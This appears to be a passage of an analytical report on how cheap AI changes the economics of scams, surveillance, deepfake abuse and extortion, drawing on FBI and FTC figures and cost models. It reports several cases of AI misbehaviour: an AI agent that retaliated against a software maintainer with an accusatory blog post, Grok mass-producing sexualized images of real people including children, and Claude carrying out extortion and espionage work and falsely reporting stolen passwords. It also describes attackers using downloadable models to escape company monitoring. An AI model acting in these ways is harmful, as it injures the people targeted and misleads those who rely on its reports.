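A company that hosts a model may be able to see an operation before any target complains. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) shows posts from six X accounts whose text matched a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. The posts appeared to readers to come from six separate people, but OpenAI could see that one customer had produced all the text.

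Operators also reveal a lot when they use a chatbot for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to manage logins and interactions on several social media platforms and had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. The accounts were part of a political influence campaign, but fraud syndicates also use chatbots for internal work.

An AI company can link accounts and so ban many of them together, as OpenAI did with the fake dating agency in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports action within three months against networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, reports another group ban in August 2026. Such a ban makes k large in the formula, but R may be small, since a chatbot account costs far less than $500 and a banned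 customer can try to open another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after earlier action against it.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. The same 2025 report found that offenders increasingly seemed to use several AI models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they seldom limit themselves to one platform. And the early stages of a romance fraud look harmless on their own, as the filter tests by Gressel and colleagues showed.

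An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer avoids monitoring by AI companies. Czybik and colleagues used this setup because they expected a real attacker to value secrecy. Such models lag behind the best ones, so attackers have to choose between quality and privacy, but the choice gets easier as downloadable models improve.

By mid-2025, downloadable models were good enough for long conversations. The researchers who built Chatterbox first tried OpenAI's models, but these often refused to play a gullible victim and wrote in an unnatural style, so the researchers switched to DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi K2. They rented both through a hosting company, so using a downloadable model can still involve a company.

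### Victims' reports and the risk of arrest

Most fraud probably never reaches the authorities. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received reports of about $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024, according to figures cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC put the true total at up to $195.9 billion. At that upper estimate, victims reported about 6% of the money they lost.

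Even so, police receive more reports than they can investigate individually. The FBI's internet crime center received over a million complaints in 2025. Even Singapore's police charged only about one mule or scammer for every 36 scam cases recorded in the first half of 2026. Many of the people charged were probably mules, who are easier to find than the organizers.

More victims should raise the chance of arrest, but only if somebody connects their reports. In the worked example, when the cost per target falls from $200 to $20, the attackers go from 40 victims who lose $60,000 each to 1,250 who lose $6,000 each. If 6% of victims report the theft, the expensive attacks lead to two or three reports of $60,000 and the cheap ones to 75 reports of $6,000. Together, the 75 reports describe a $450,000 theft by one group, but if they are spread over dozens of police forces, few detectives will have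 time for such small cases.

Large thefts attract attention even with only one victim. The theft of over $245 million from the man in Washington led to charges against more than a dozen people. If AI moves individualized attacks toward people of modest means, more thefts will be too small to get that kind of investigation unless police pool their reports.

Arrest also differs from losing a profile, which an attacker can replace for $500. Suppose each victim adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of arrest. An attacker with 40 victims then runs a 0.4% risk, and one with 1,250 victims runs a 12% risk but also has much higher proceeds. If the attacker would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, the risk costs $100 per victim, which raises the value threshold by only $200. If each victim instead added a 1 in 100 chance of arrest, the threshold would rise by $20,000.

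The deterrent may be weaker for a syndicate's leaders, since police can arrest callers and mules without reaching them. Automation could weaken it further, because an operation with fewer workers has fewer people who might talk to the police.

### Decoys

Defenders can also add decoys. Herley proposed phantom targets, such as fake online bank accounts, which look promising to an attacker but contain nothing. Like fake replies to scam emails, they do less damage when the attacker's labor is cheap. If the worked example had nine decoys for every real target and the attacker couldn't tell them apart, the threshold would return to its pre-AI level of $40,000 at $20 per attempt, but would rise only to $4,000 at $2 per attempt.

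Chatterbox's results suggest how much scammer effort decoys can absorb. *Victim as a Service* reports that 4,725 scammer accounts contacted Chatterbox's decoy personas over seven weeks in 2025, and the decoys replied to 568 of them. Conversations averaged 44 messages and lasted almost eight days on average, excluding the shortest ones. The scammers wrote 21,096 messages, twice as many as the decoys did.

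If each of those messages took a minute, the fraudsters spent about 350 hours, worth $1,900 at $5.47 an hour. The decoys' LLMs cost around $2 a day, or about $100 in total, so each dollar of computing wasted about $19 of labor. If LLMs had written the fraudsters' messages at the late 2026 prices estimated earlier, the fraudsters would have lost only $23 to $169. At the low end of that range, the defender would have spent more than the fraudsters lost, even before paying the people who supervise the decoys.

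Some fraudsters already worry about wasting time. One wrote in Nigerian slang that wasting time on such a person costs money. Others asked whether they were talking to a real human, and fraudsters requested a selfie in a fifth of the conversations.

Decoys can hurt fraudsters more by finding out where they want the money sent. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a system that answered known email scammers for five months, with an LLM drafting the replies and a person approving them. It wrote to 2,638 addresses, and 48.7% responded. About 32% of those, or roughly 400, disclosed details such as a mule's account number, which the operators passed to banks and the authorities. If half of these disclosures led a bank to close an account that cost $500 to replace, fraudsters lost about $100,000, and cheaper labor does not reduce that loss.

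Slow frauds provide less evidence for detection. In the Chatterbox conversations, fraudsters typically mentioned payment details only after 70 messages or more. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of conversations and in 7.7% of those that moved to WhatsApp.

Satyam and colleagues modeled what happens when both sides use AI. In their simulation, a scammer tries to work out from each reply whether the other party is a victim or a decoy, while the decoy tries to keep the conversation going until the scammer reveals an account. The scammer gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for every exchange with a decoy, and loses 20 for giving up. Decoys uncovered the most accounts, 81 per 1,000 contacts, when they made up about 45% of contacts. Above that share, scammers became so suspicious that they ended most conversations with decoys early. Scamming stopped being profitable when decoys made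 up about 58% of contacts.

The 58% depends heavily on the cost of conversation. With 30% decoys, the scammer gained an average of about 53 points per conversation with a real victim and lost an average of about 32 per conversation with a decoy. If cheaper conversation cut that loss to 4 points and nothing else changed, decoys would have to make up about 93% of contacts before scamming became unprofitable.

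When Satyam and colleagues cut the cost of conversation to one-eighth in a simulation, scammers' average payoff rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points. But the scammers screened less carefully and revealed accounts to 32% of decoys instead of 22%. They used up their 50 mule accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758. Losing accounts sooner benefits defenders only if the accounts are hard to replace, and the simulation assumes that scammers can't replace them at all.

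The paper also concludes that defenders win the arms race when both sides improve equally fast. Its evidence for this is weak, because at every step after the starting point, the decoys had improved more at imitating victims than the scammers had at detecting decoys. When only the scammers improved, the share of decoys that obtained an account fell from 22.9% to 2.4%.

Defenders would also need more decoys as attackers approach more people. When the simulation spread the same decoys over eight times as many contacts, the scammer's payoff nearly doubled, and the 50 accounts lasted 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077. If fraudsters approached ten million real people, defenders would need almost 14 million decoys to make up 58% of contacts.

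## Attacks that do not end in a payment

Closing mule accounts and delaying transfers stops only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, track a journalist or copy a company's designs succeeds once they have done the harm or obtained the information, and they have no money to launder.

The test of whether an attack is worthwhile changes accordingly. Let b be the most the attacker would pay for the harm or the information, with s the chance of success and c the cost per target, as before. The attack is worthwhile if

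s × b > c.

When an attack does not seek a payment, the victim's wealth does not matter, so having no savings is no protection. An attacker with a grudge also skips the work of searching for viable targets, because they already know whom they want to harm.

A fraudster can profit from almost any stranger with enough money, while few people would pay anything to hurt a given stranger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a population of a million, 100 people would pay at least $200 to humiliate somebody they know, 1,000 would pay at least $20, 20,000 would pay at least $1, and the rest have no wish to do it. If every attack succeeds, cutting the cost from $200 to $20 raises the number of attacks from 100 to 1,000, and cutting it to $1 raises the number to 20,000. Cutting it to a cent adds none, because everyone who wants to humiliate somebody would already do it for $1.

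### What it costs to follow somebody

Surveillance became cheap long before LLMs. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to track one person around the clock for 28 days. They chose 28 days because police in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case, had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
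|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $184,800 |
| GPS device on the target's car | 36 cents | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | 4 cents to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

A target can easily notice or lose a single agent or car, so it is more realistic to compare the GPS device with the five cars, which cost 770 times as much. In the *Jones* case, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance took so many people that police rarely attempted it. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts restrict a new technique when it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one, to replace the lost practical obstacle with a legal one.

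AI does little to reduce the remaining costs in the table. Of the $240 for GPS tracking, $200 pays two agents to install the device and later remove it, one working while the other keeps watch. Phone tracking avoids the visit to the car but needs the carrier's cooperation, and the most expensive carrier charged 93 times as much as the cheapest.

The figures also leave out the time spent reading the results. An agent who follows a suspect sees where the suspect goes, but a GPS device produces 672 hours of records that somebody has to interpret. If an agent spends an hour a day on them at $50, the reading costs $1,400, almost six times as much as the tracking.

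AI could make a large difference here. With $10 million, an agency could follow 54 people for four weeks, using five cars for each person. With GPS devices and human readers, it could track about 6,100 people. If software did the reading for $1 per person per day, the number would rise to about 37,000. A dollar a day is a cautious assumption if, as estimated earlier, a model can now read a whole mailbox for between 50 cents and a few dollars. Conversations are cheap to process too. Carlini and colleagues paid at most $15 to have a model search the Enron recordings. At Bankston and Soltani's rate, paying an agent to listen to them would have cost $1,150.

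The Enron tests measure the cost of reading, but not how accurately a model would identify a dissident or a witness. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of 37,000 people, 370 innocent people would be suspects. A police force that has to prove its cases would need staff to check them all, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people might not check them.

The saving matters most to organizations with many targets. A stalker obsessed with one person will probably read everything that person writes without being paid, but a government that wants to unmask 10,000 anonymous critics would have to pay people to do that reading. Running the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested in 2026 on all 10,000 would cost $10,000 to $40,000, though it would probably identify a far smaller share of them than it did of Hacker News users.

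### Sexualized fake images

Sexualized fake images of real people are the clearest case of an attack once limited mainly by the work each target required. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) explains that older methods took considerable technical skill. Later methods needed about 20 clear photographs of the person, which made celebrities easier targets. Now one photograph is enough, and some services charge as little as 6 cents per image. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the victim or even contact them.

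The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The true share among those surveyed is probably higher, because victims can report only the images they know about.

Children are often the targets. A study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year (UNICEF, *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, 2026). In some of the countries, this happened to one child in 25. The total must be an extrapolation, since no study could interview that many victims.

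Hired email break-ins, which cost a few hundred dollars each, affected only about one Google account in a million. The figures measure different things, but one would expect a gap this large if many people mildly wish to violate somebody's privacy and very few would pay hundreds of dollars to do it.

Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected posts from a forum where users request sexualized fake images of people and volunteers make them. Automated classifiers identified 24,105 of these images. People who weren't celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, and the researchers conclude that the practice has shifted toward ordinary people. That comparison is weak, because the best-known site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. The requests are better evidence of demand, since this forum had no such rule. Of 16,876 requests, three-quarters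 were for people who weren't famous, often somebody the requester apparently knew.

The researchers could match only 23% of the requests to a resulting image. The true share is probably higher, because the matching relied on face recognition, but many requests clearly went unanswered. The requesters generally lacked the skill to make the images themselves and relied on others to do it. Just 61 named users posted a fifth of all the fakes, and the busiest posted 780, or 19 a day. Requests surged whenever that person opened a new thread. So even when an image costs pennies, the time of the people making the images can still limit how many are made, at least for requesters who want them for free.

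### When a chatbot answered the requests

A few weeks before the forum study began, Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, had removed that bottleneck. Users could ask it to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December 2025, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

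Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexualized:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | 65% |
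| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The higher estimate covers more days and more kinds of people, and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the center didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, so some of the 3 million images may not have been attacks. The estimates also don't show how many people were victims, since one woman could appear in many images.

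The center also estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualized images of children, based on 101 in its sample. Even if every image in the sample was classified correctly, the count is small enough that the true number could, by chance, be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Conger and colleagues trace the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Millions of people then learned that they could make such images with a short request, and saw others doing so in public. This publicity, rather than a fall in price, seems to explain the surge. Many of the people it reached probably had no lasting grudge and would never have looked for a specialized service. The invented example fixed the number of people who wanted to humiliate somebody at 20,000, but the Grok episode suggests that a popular product can raise that number quickly.

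### What restrictions and bans did

X reduced the number of images significantly within days by limiting Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January. A week later it barred Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards. Grok's app and website continued to generate sexual images in private. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

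The restriction to paying users shows that having to pay can be an obstacle even for attackers who don't want money. A subscription costs little, but buying one takes a moment's thought and records the buyer's name, which may be enough to deter someone acting on a whim.

Companies that sell these images are even more exposed, because to make a profit they need advertising, app stores and a way to take payment. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as harmless services and took payment through Apple and Google. Apple removed 19 apps, Google had already removed most of those in its store, and Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts.

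The sellers kept coming back, as the online pharmacies did after losing their banks. At one point the network registered about 30 new websites a week. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 such apps, although Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit them. Removed apps kept working on phones that already had them.

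Removing sellers also does not stop people from running freely downloadable models. Most of the fakes that Cui and colleagues could trace came from such models. Users shared links to modified versions through an archive, and 63% of the versions there had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded elsewhere.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly share intimate images of someone without consent, or to threaten to, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, as The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, Newsroom America reported, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how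 to complain about platforms that miss the deadline.

Early evidence on the law is discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the weeks around the House of Representatives' vote to pass the law in April 2025. Within a week of the vote, one of the largest websites for such images closed after losing a crucial service provider. They tracked three other forums until September 2025 and used the forums' other pornographic content to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. Posts and requests for fakes stayed at or above that estimate on all three, and they found no sign that the forums were removing images.

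They conclude that activity moved instead of shrinking. The evidence only partly supports this, because the increases on the three forums could be smaller than the activity lost when the site closed. On one forum, the increase started before the vote. Image-making software was also improving, which would increase the number of fakes but not of other pornography. The study ended eight months before the removal deadline took effect, so it can't show whether that part of the law works.

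European rules have not yet produced a clear result. The British regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X over Grok in January 2026 and in October was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in December, when an EU ban on AI apps that digitally undress people took effect. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. In the United States, courts may strike down a ban on the technology itself. Musk's company xAI has sued to block one in Minnesota, and Masnick, who writes about technology law and has little sympathy for xAI, thinks the ban is clearly unconstitutional.

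### An AI agent attacks a programmer

A case from February 2026 suggests that an attack may not need a person with a grudge. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the post was 1,100 words long and that the agent published it eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

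The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it was published. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

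Shambaugh calls this kind of attack cheap, hard to trace and effective. The first two claims are plausible, but his own case is poor evidence that the attack is effective. He knew at once that the author was an AI, spent hours that day writing a reply, and says the reply has worked so far. He had the time and expertise to do this, and he worries that "the next thousand people won't be ready". Someone could be much worse off if their employer found such a post before they did.

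### The limits that remain

Attacks that do not end in a payment do not need banks or money mules. If anything limits individualized attacks of this kind, it has to be motive, legal risk, distribution or physical work. How strong these limits are depends on who is attacking.

The main limit on private attackers is motive. Even if humiliating somebody took no work, most people wouldn't want to do it, so the number of attacks would stay below the number of people with a photograph online. This limit doesn't apply to a government that wants to silence its critics, since it may want to watch or intimidate hundreds of thousands of people. AI agents that retaliate on their own would weaken the limit for everyone, but one disputed case doesn't show that this will become common.

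Legal risk can replace much of the lost labor cost. In the invented example, suppose an attack is nearly free but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $20,000 to avoid. That risk is equivalent to a $20 fee and cuts the number of attacks from 20,000 to 1,000. A 1 in 100 chance is equivalent to a $200 fee and leaves only 100 attacks. People who attack somebody they know are also easier to identify, because the list of suspects is short.

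The threat of punishment deters attackers only if they believe they will be caught. Wiedeking, in *"Auszieh"-Apps verboten*, reports that victims often struggle to find out who is behind an illegal image, and that reporting one can be laborious and humiliating. Germany is planning a new procedure for getting that information from platforms. Punishment is also a weak deterrent for governments that spy on their own citizens, because they have little to fear from their own police.

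An image or accusation does most of its damage to someone's reputation when other people see it. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and the victims may never learn of them. Grok, by contrast, posted its images on a large social network, often where the victim could see them. Platforms can therefore prevent much of the public harm. But surveillance doesn't require an audience, and a student can send a fake directly to classmates, who will have seen it long before a 48-hour deadline expires.

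When an attack requires physical work, that work remains the strongest limit. Software can work out a target's likely route home from months of location data, but somebody still has to fit the tracking device, wait outside the house or carry out a threat of violence. If an attack needs $200 of such work and $1,400 of reading, software that does the reading for free cuts the total cost from $1,600 to $200, making the attack at most eight times cheaper. The cheap-labor argument is already largely right for sexualized fakes, which need neither physical work nor a cash-out, and ordinary people have become targets in large numbers. The argument is much weaker for stalking and violence, and for mass surveillance it depends mainly on whether the government already has the data.

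## What recorded attacks and losses show so far

The two positions imply different patterns in crime records. In the worked example, cutting the cost per target from $200 to $20 multiplied the number of victims by 32 and reduced the average loss to a tenth. If labor has been the main limit, cheap AI should produce many more victims and more approaches that use personal details, and average losses should fall as attackers reach people of modest means. If cashing out is the limit, the number of victims should stay fairly flat while attackers concentrate on richer people, so average losses should rise. Launderers should also charge more, because more attackers would be competing for their services.

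Police and consumer agencies don't count individualized attacks separately. The closest categories they report are frauds that depend on conversation, such as investment and romance scams.

### American losses before and after chatbots

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The 2024 complaint count comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

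| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

From 2020 to 2024, complaints rose by only 9% while the average loss more than tripled, which is roughly what the cash-out argument predicts. In 2025, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by 7%.

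Much of the increase came too early for AI to explain it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by about 27% a year over the next three years. Figures in the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) show a similar pattern, rising from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022 and $15.9 billion in 2025. Whatever caused the growth before ChatGPT may also have contributed to the growth after it.

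### More victims of slow frauds

The totals mix bulk phishing with frauds that take months, so the individual crime types are more informative.

| Crime type | Complaints, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 | Change | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% | $37,500 | $40,100 |
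| Government impersonation | 17,367 | 32,424 | +87% | $23,400 | $24,600 |
| Fake technical support | 36,002 | 47,794 | +33% | $40,700 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 21,442 | 24,768 | +16% | $129,200 | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 193,407 | 191,561 | −1% | $400 | $1,100 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company to send money. In both years, about a quarter of complaints have no listed crime type, so the growth didn't come from the FBI classifying a larger share of them.

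Complaints about frauds that depend on conversation rose sharply while complaints about phishing stayed level, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on cash-outs. Cheap labor should produce many more complaints and a clearly smaller average loss, but only investment fraud shows both. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, the main business of the scam compounds, rose by 48% to 61,559, while losses rose by 25% to $7.2 billion, so the average loss fell by about 16%.

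The change is small compared with the worked example, where a tenfold drop in the cost per target would make an eighth of the population worth attacking. If cheaper attacks alone had caused the change, the 14% fall in the average investment loss would imply a 14% fall in the cost per target, and the 52% rise in complaints would imply a fall of about 24%.

The FBI may have contributed to the smaller average loss. Its Operation Level Up identifies victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. People who learn of a fraud early have lost less, and some of them then file complaints. But complaints rose by about 20,000, so even if every notified victim filed one, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase.

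Separating older victims from the rest reveals two trends.

| Investment fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints from people aged 60 or over | 6,443 | 9,448 | 16,926 |
| Their average loss | $192,900 | $194,100 | $207,900 |
| Complaints from everyone else | 33,127 | 38,471 | 56,058 |
| Their average loss | $100,400 | $123,100 | $91,500 |

In 2025, older people filed 79% more complaints and lost slightly more each, while everyone else filed 46% more and lost 26% less each. So attackers seem to have found more victims among both the rich and people of modest means, which neither argument predicts in its simple form.

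The age figures need some caution, because people don't have to give their age and "everyone else" includes those who didn't. Older people's share of phishing complaints rose from less than 1% in 2023 to 25% in 2025. A change that large probably reflects how people fill in the form more than whom attackers choose.

Sextortion, in which the attacker threatens to publish intimate images, already reaches people with very little money. Victims under 30 filed more than 33,000 sextortion complaints in 2025 and lost an average of about $260. Some of these complaints are probably about bulk emails whose senders falsely claim to have such images. Extortion complaints overall rose by 79% in 2024 and by 3% in 2025, which is too uneven to show a clear trend.

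Complaints about harassment and stalking rose by 85% in 2025, and complaints about government impersonation rose just as fast. If cheaper labor were driving the growth, we would expect harassment and stalking to grow fastest, because those attackers usually don't need a way to collect stolen money, while government impersonators do.

### A small share of victims lose most of the money

The FTC, which runs a separate database, in June 2026 put reported losses for 2025 at about $16 billion, around 25% more than in 2024. Fraud reports rose about 15%, from 2.6 million to 3 million. The FTC also receives reports from the FBI's complaint center, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

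The FTC says a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more has driven most of the growth in fraud losses since 2020. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, this age group filed 1,136 reports of six-figure losses in 2020 and 6,769 in 2025. Those 6,769 reports were 6% of the group's loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money lost, an average of about $310,000 each. If six-figure losses had the same average in 2020, their growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

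The typical loss is much smaller. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) reports that the median loss in this age group held at about $900 in 2025. For all ages, the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Fraud and Scams* puts the median at roughly $500 in 2024.

This concentration fits the cash-out argument, but cheap labor could also produce it. If labor is cheap, an attacker can keep talking to the same person and may extract a series of payments that add up to a six-figure loss. British romance fraud victims make almost ten payments on average. Total losses per victim therefore don't show whether attackers chose richer people or took more from each one.

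The number of people who lose money has also grown faster than the number who report an attempt. In 2024, fraud reports stayed level, but the FTC found that the share of people reporting a loss rose from 27% to 38%, which implies that about 40% more people lost money. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 11%, as we would expect if attackers' labor had become cheaper.

A 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure found that people encountered scams about as often as before, but the share of victims who lost money more than doubled. If attackers make the same number of attempts and succeed twice as often, the value threshold falls as much as it would if each attempt cost half as much. More persuasive AI could explain the increase, but so could easier ways to pay or a growing tendency to ignore scams that fail.

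Nearly two-thirds of victims reportedly pay within 24 hours, so long persuasion can't explain most successful frauds. AI might still help with a quick fraud by finding out whom to imitate, but it has no time to build trust over months. Slow frauds account for a larger share of the money stolen than of the victims. Investment fraud, for example, made up 7% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but 41% of the losses.

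### Singapore and Britain

Recorded scams in Singapore fell by 28% in 2025 while the median loss rose, even though attackers can use the same AI models there as in any other country. This fits the cash-out argument and shows that successful scams don't have to increase as AI gets cheaper. The drop doesn't show that attackers made fewer attempts worldwide, since some may have moved to countries with weaker defenses.

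British fraud totals rise or fall depending on how one dates the cases. But losses from investment and romance scams reached a record in 2025, while losses from quicker scams declined. As in the United States, losses shifted toward the frauds that need the most conversation.

### What the FBI's AI figures measure

In 2025 the FBI began labeling complaints as "AI related". It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

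The $40,000 average for AI complaints is almost twice the average for all complaints, mainly because so many AI complaints concern investments. The difference is less consistent among frauds of the same type.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | Average loss, AI related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
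| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |

AI-related losses are smaller than other losses of the same type for romance and technical support fraud, but larger for the other three types. If AI were mainly making it practical to target people with little money, we would expect AI-related losses to be smaller for every type.

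The label is a poor measure of what attackers do, because it applies to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. It would presumably include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading system", even if a person wrote every message, but would miss someone who talked to a chatbot for months without suspecting it. The label can also cover attacks that aren't individualized. For example, the FBI cites AI-generated celebrity videos as one use of AI in investment fraud, and thousands of people may see the same video.

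The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses came to $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and says this shows that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. That doesn't follow, because the same gap would appear if most of these frauds involved no AI. Interviews with scam workers, all of whom used ChatGPT by late 2024, are much better evidence that victims' reports miss a lot of AI use. But a worker who uses a chatbot to translate still has to handle every conversation.

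### Signs of how hard it is to cash out

Some FBI cases show what thieves are willing to spend on laundering. Victims' complaints don't include launderers' fees, so they can't directly show whether laundering has become more expensive.

In gold courier scams, callers persuade people to convert their savings into cash or precious metals, which a courier then collects in person. The FBI received about 725 complaints of these scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 per complaint. Criminals evidently reserve this expensive and risky method for rich victims, as the model predicts.

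Account takeovers suggest that ordinary bank accounts for receiving stolen money are less scarce. The FBI says thieves may send money from a victim's account to 50 or more accounts at several banks at once. In the roughly 4,700 complaints about takeovers in which the thief posed as the bank's support staff, the average loss was about $76,500. Split 50 ways, a theft of that size puts only about $1,500 into each account. Criminals would be unlikely to divide the money into such small amounts if they were very short of mules, the people whose accounts receive it.

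Reusing an account has its own risks. In March 2025, the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received over $1.3 million from a Missouri victim. The account's owner was also the victim of an overpayment scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, investigators found that more than $6 million from a city government in Oregon had gone to the same account. Because the bank already knew about the account, it alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

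The FBI succeeds fairly often when it tries to freeze stolen payments. In 2025 its recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, 58% of the money at stake. The frozen money equaled about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. These figures are not evidence that thieves generally fail to get the money out, though they exclude payments that banks stopped before anyone complained.

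### Attacks that AI mostly carried out

Investigations of single operations give better evidence of what AI did than national totals. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned the accounts of a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal directed the operation, while Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped break into networks. Claude also read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

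This is close to the attack Carlini and colleagues imagined a few months earlier, in which a model reads each victim's files and tailors the threat to them. But the victims were organizations that could conceivably pay large sums, and the demands don't show that any of them paid. The case is evidence that AI can replace a team of skilled people, but only weak evidence about how many victims one person can make money from.

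In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to start using stolen credentials. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

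Spies don't need to turn what they steal into money, so the difficulty of doing that can't explain why the group stopped at about 30 targets. It may have stopped because Anthropic noticed the campaign and shut it down. The group may also have had no interest in more targets, because a government wants particular secrets.

The fake dating agency that OpenAI reported in 2026 reached more targets, apparently hundreds at a time, but people still pressed the victims for payment.

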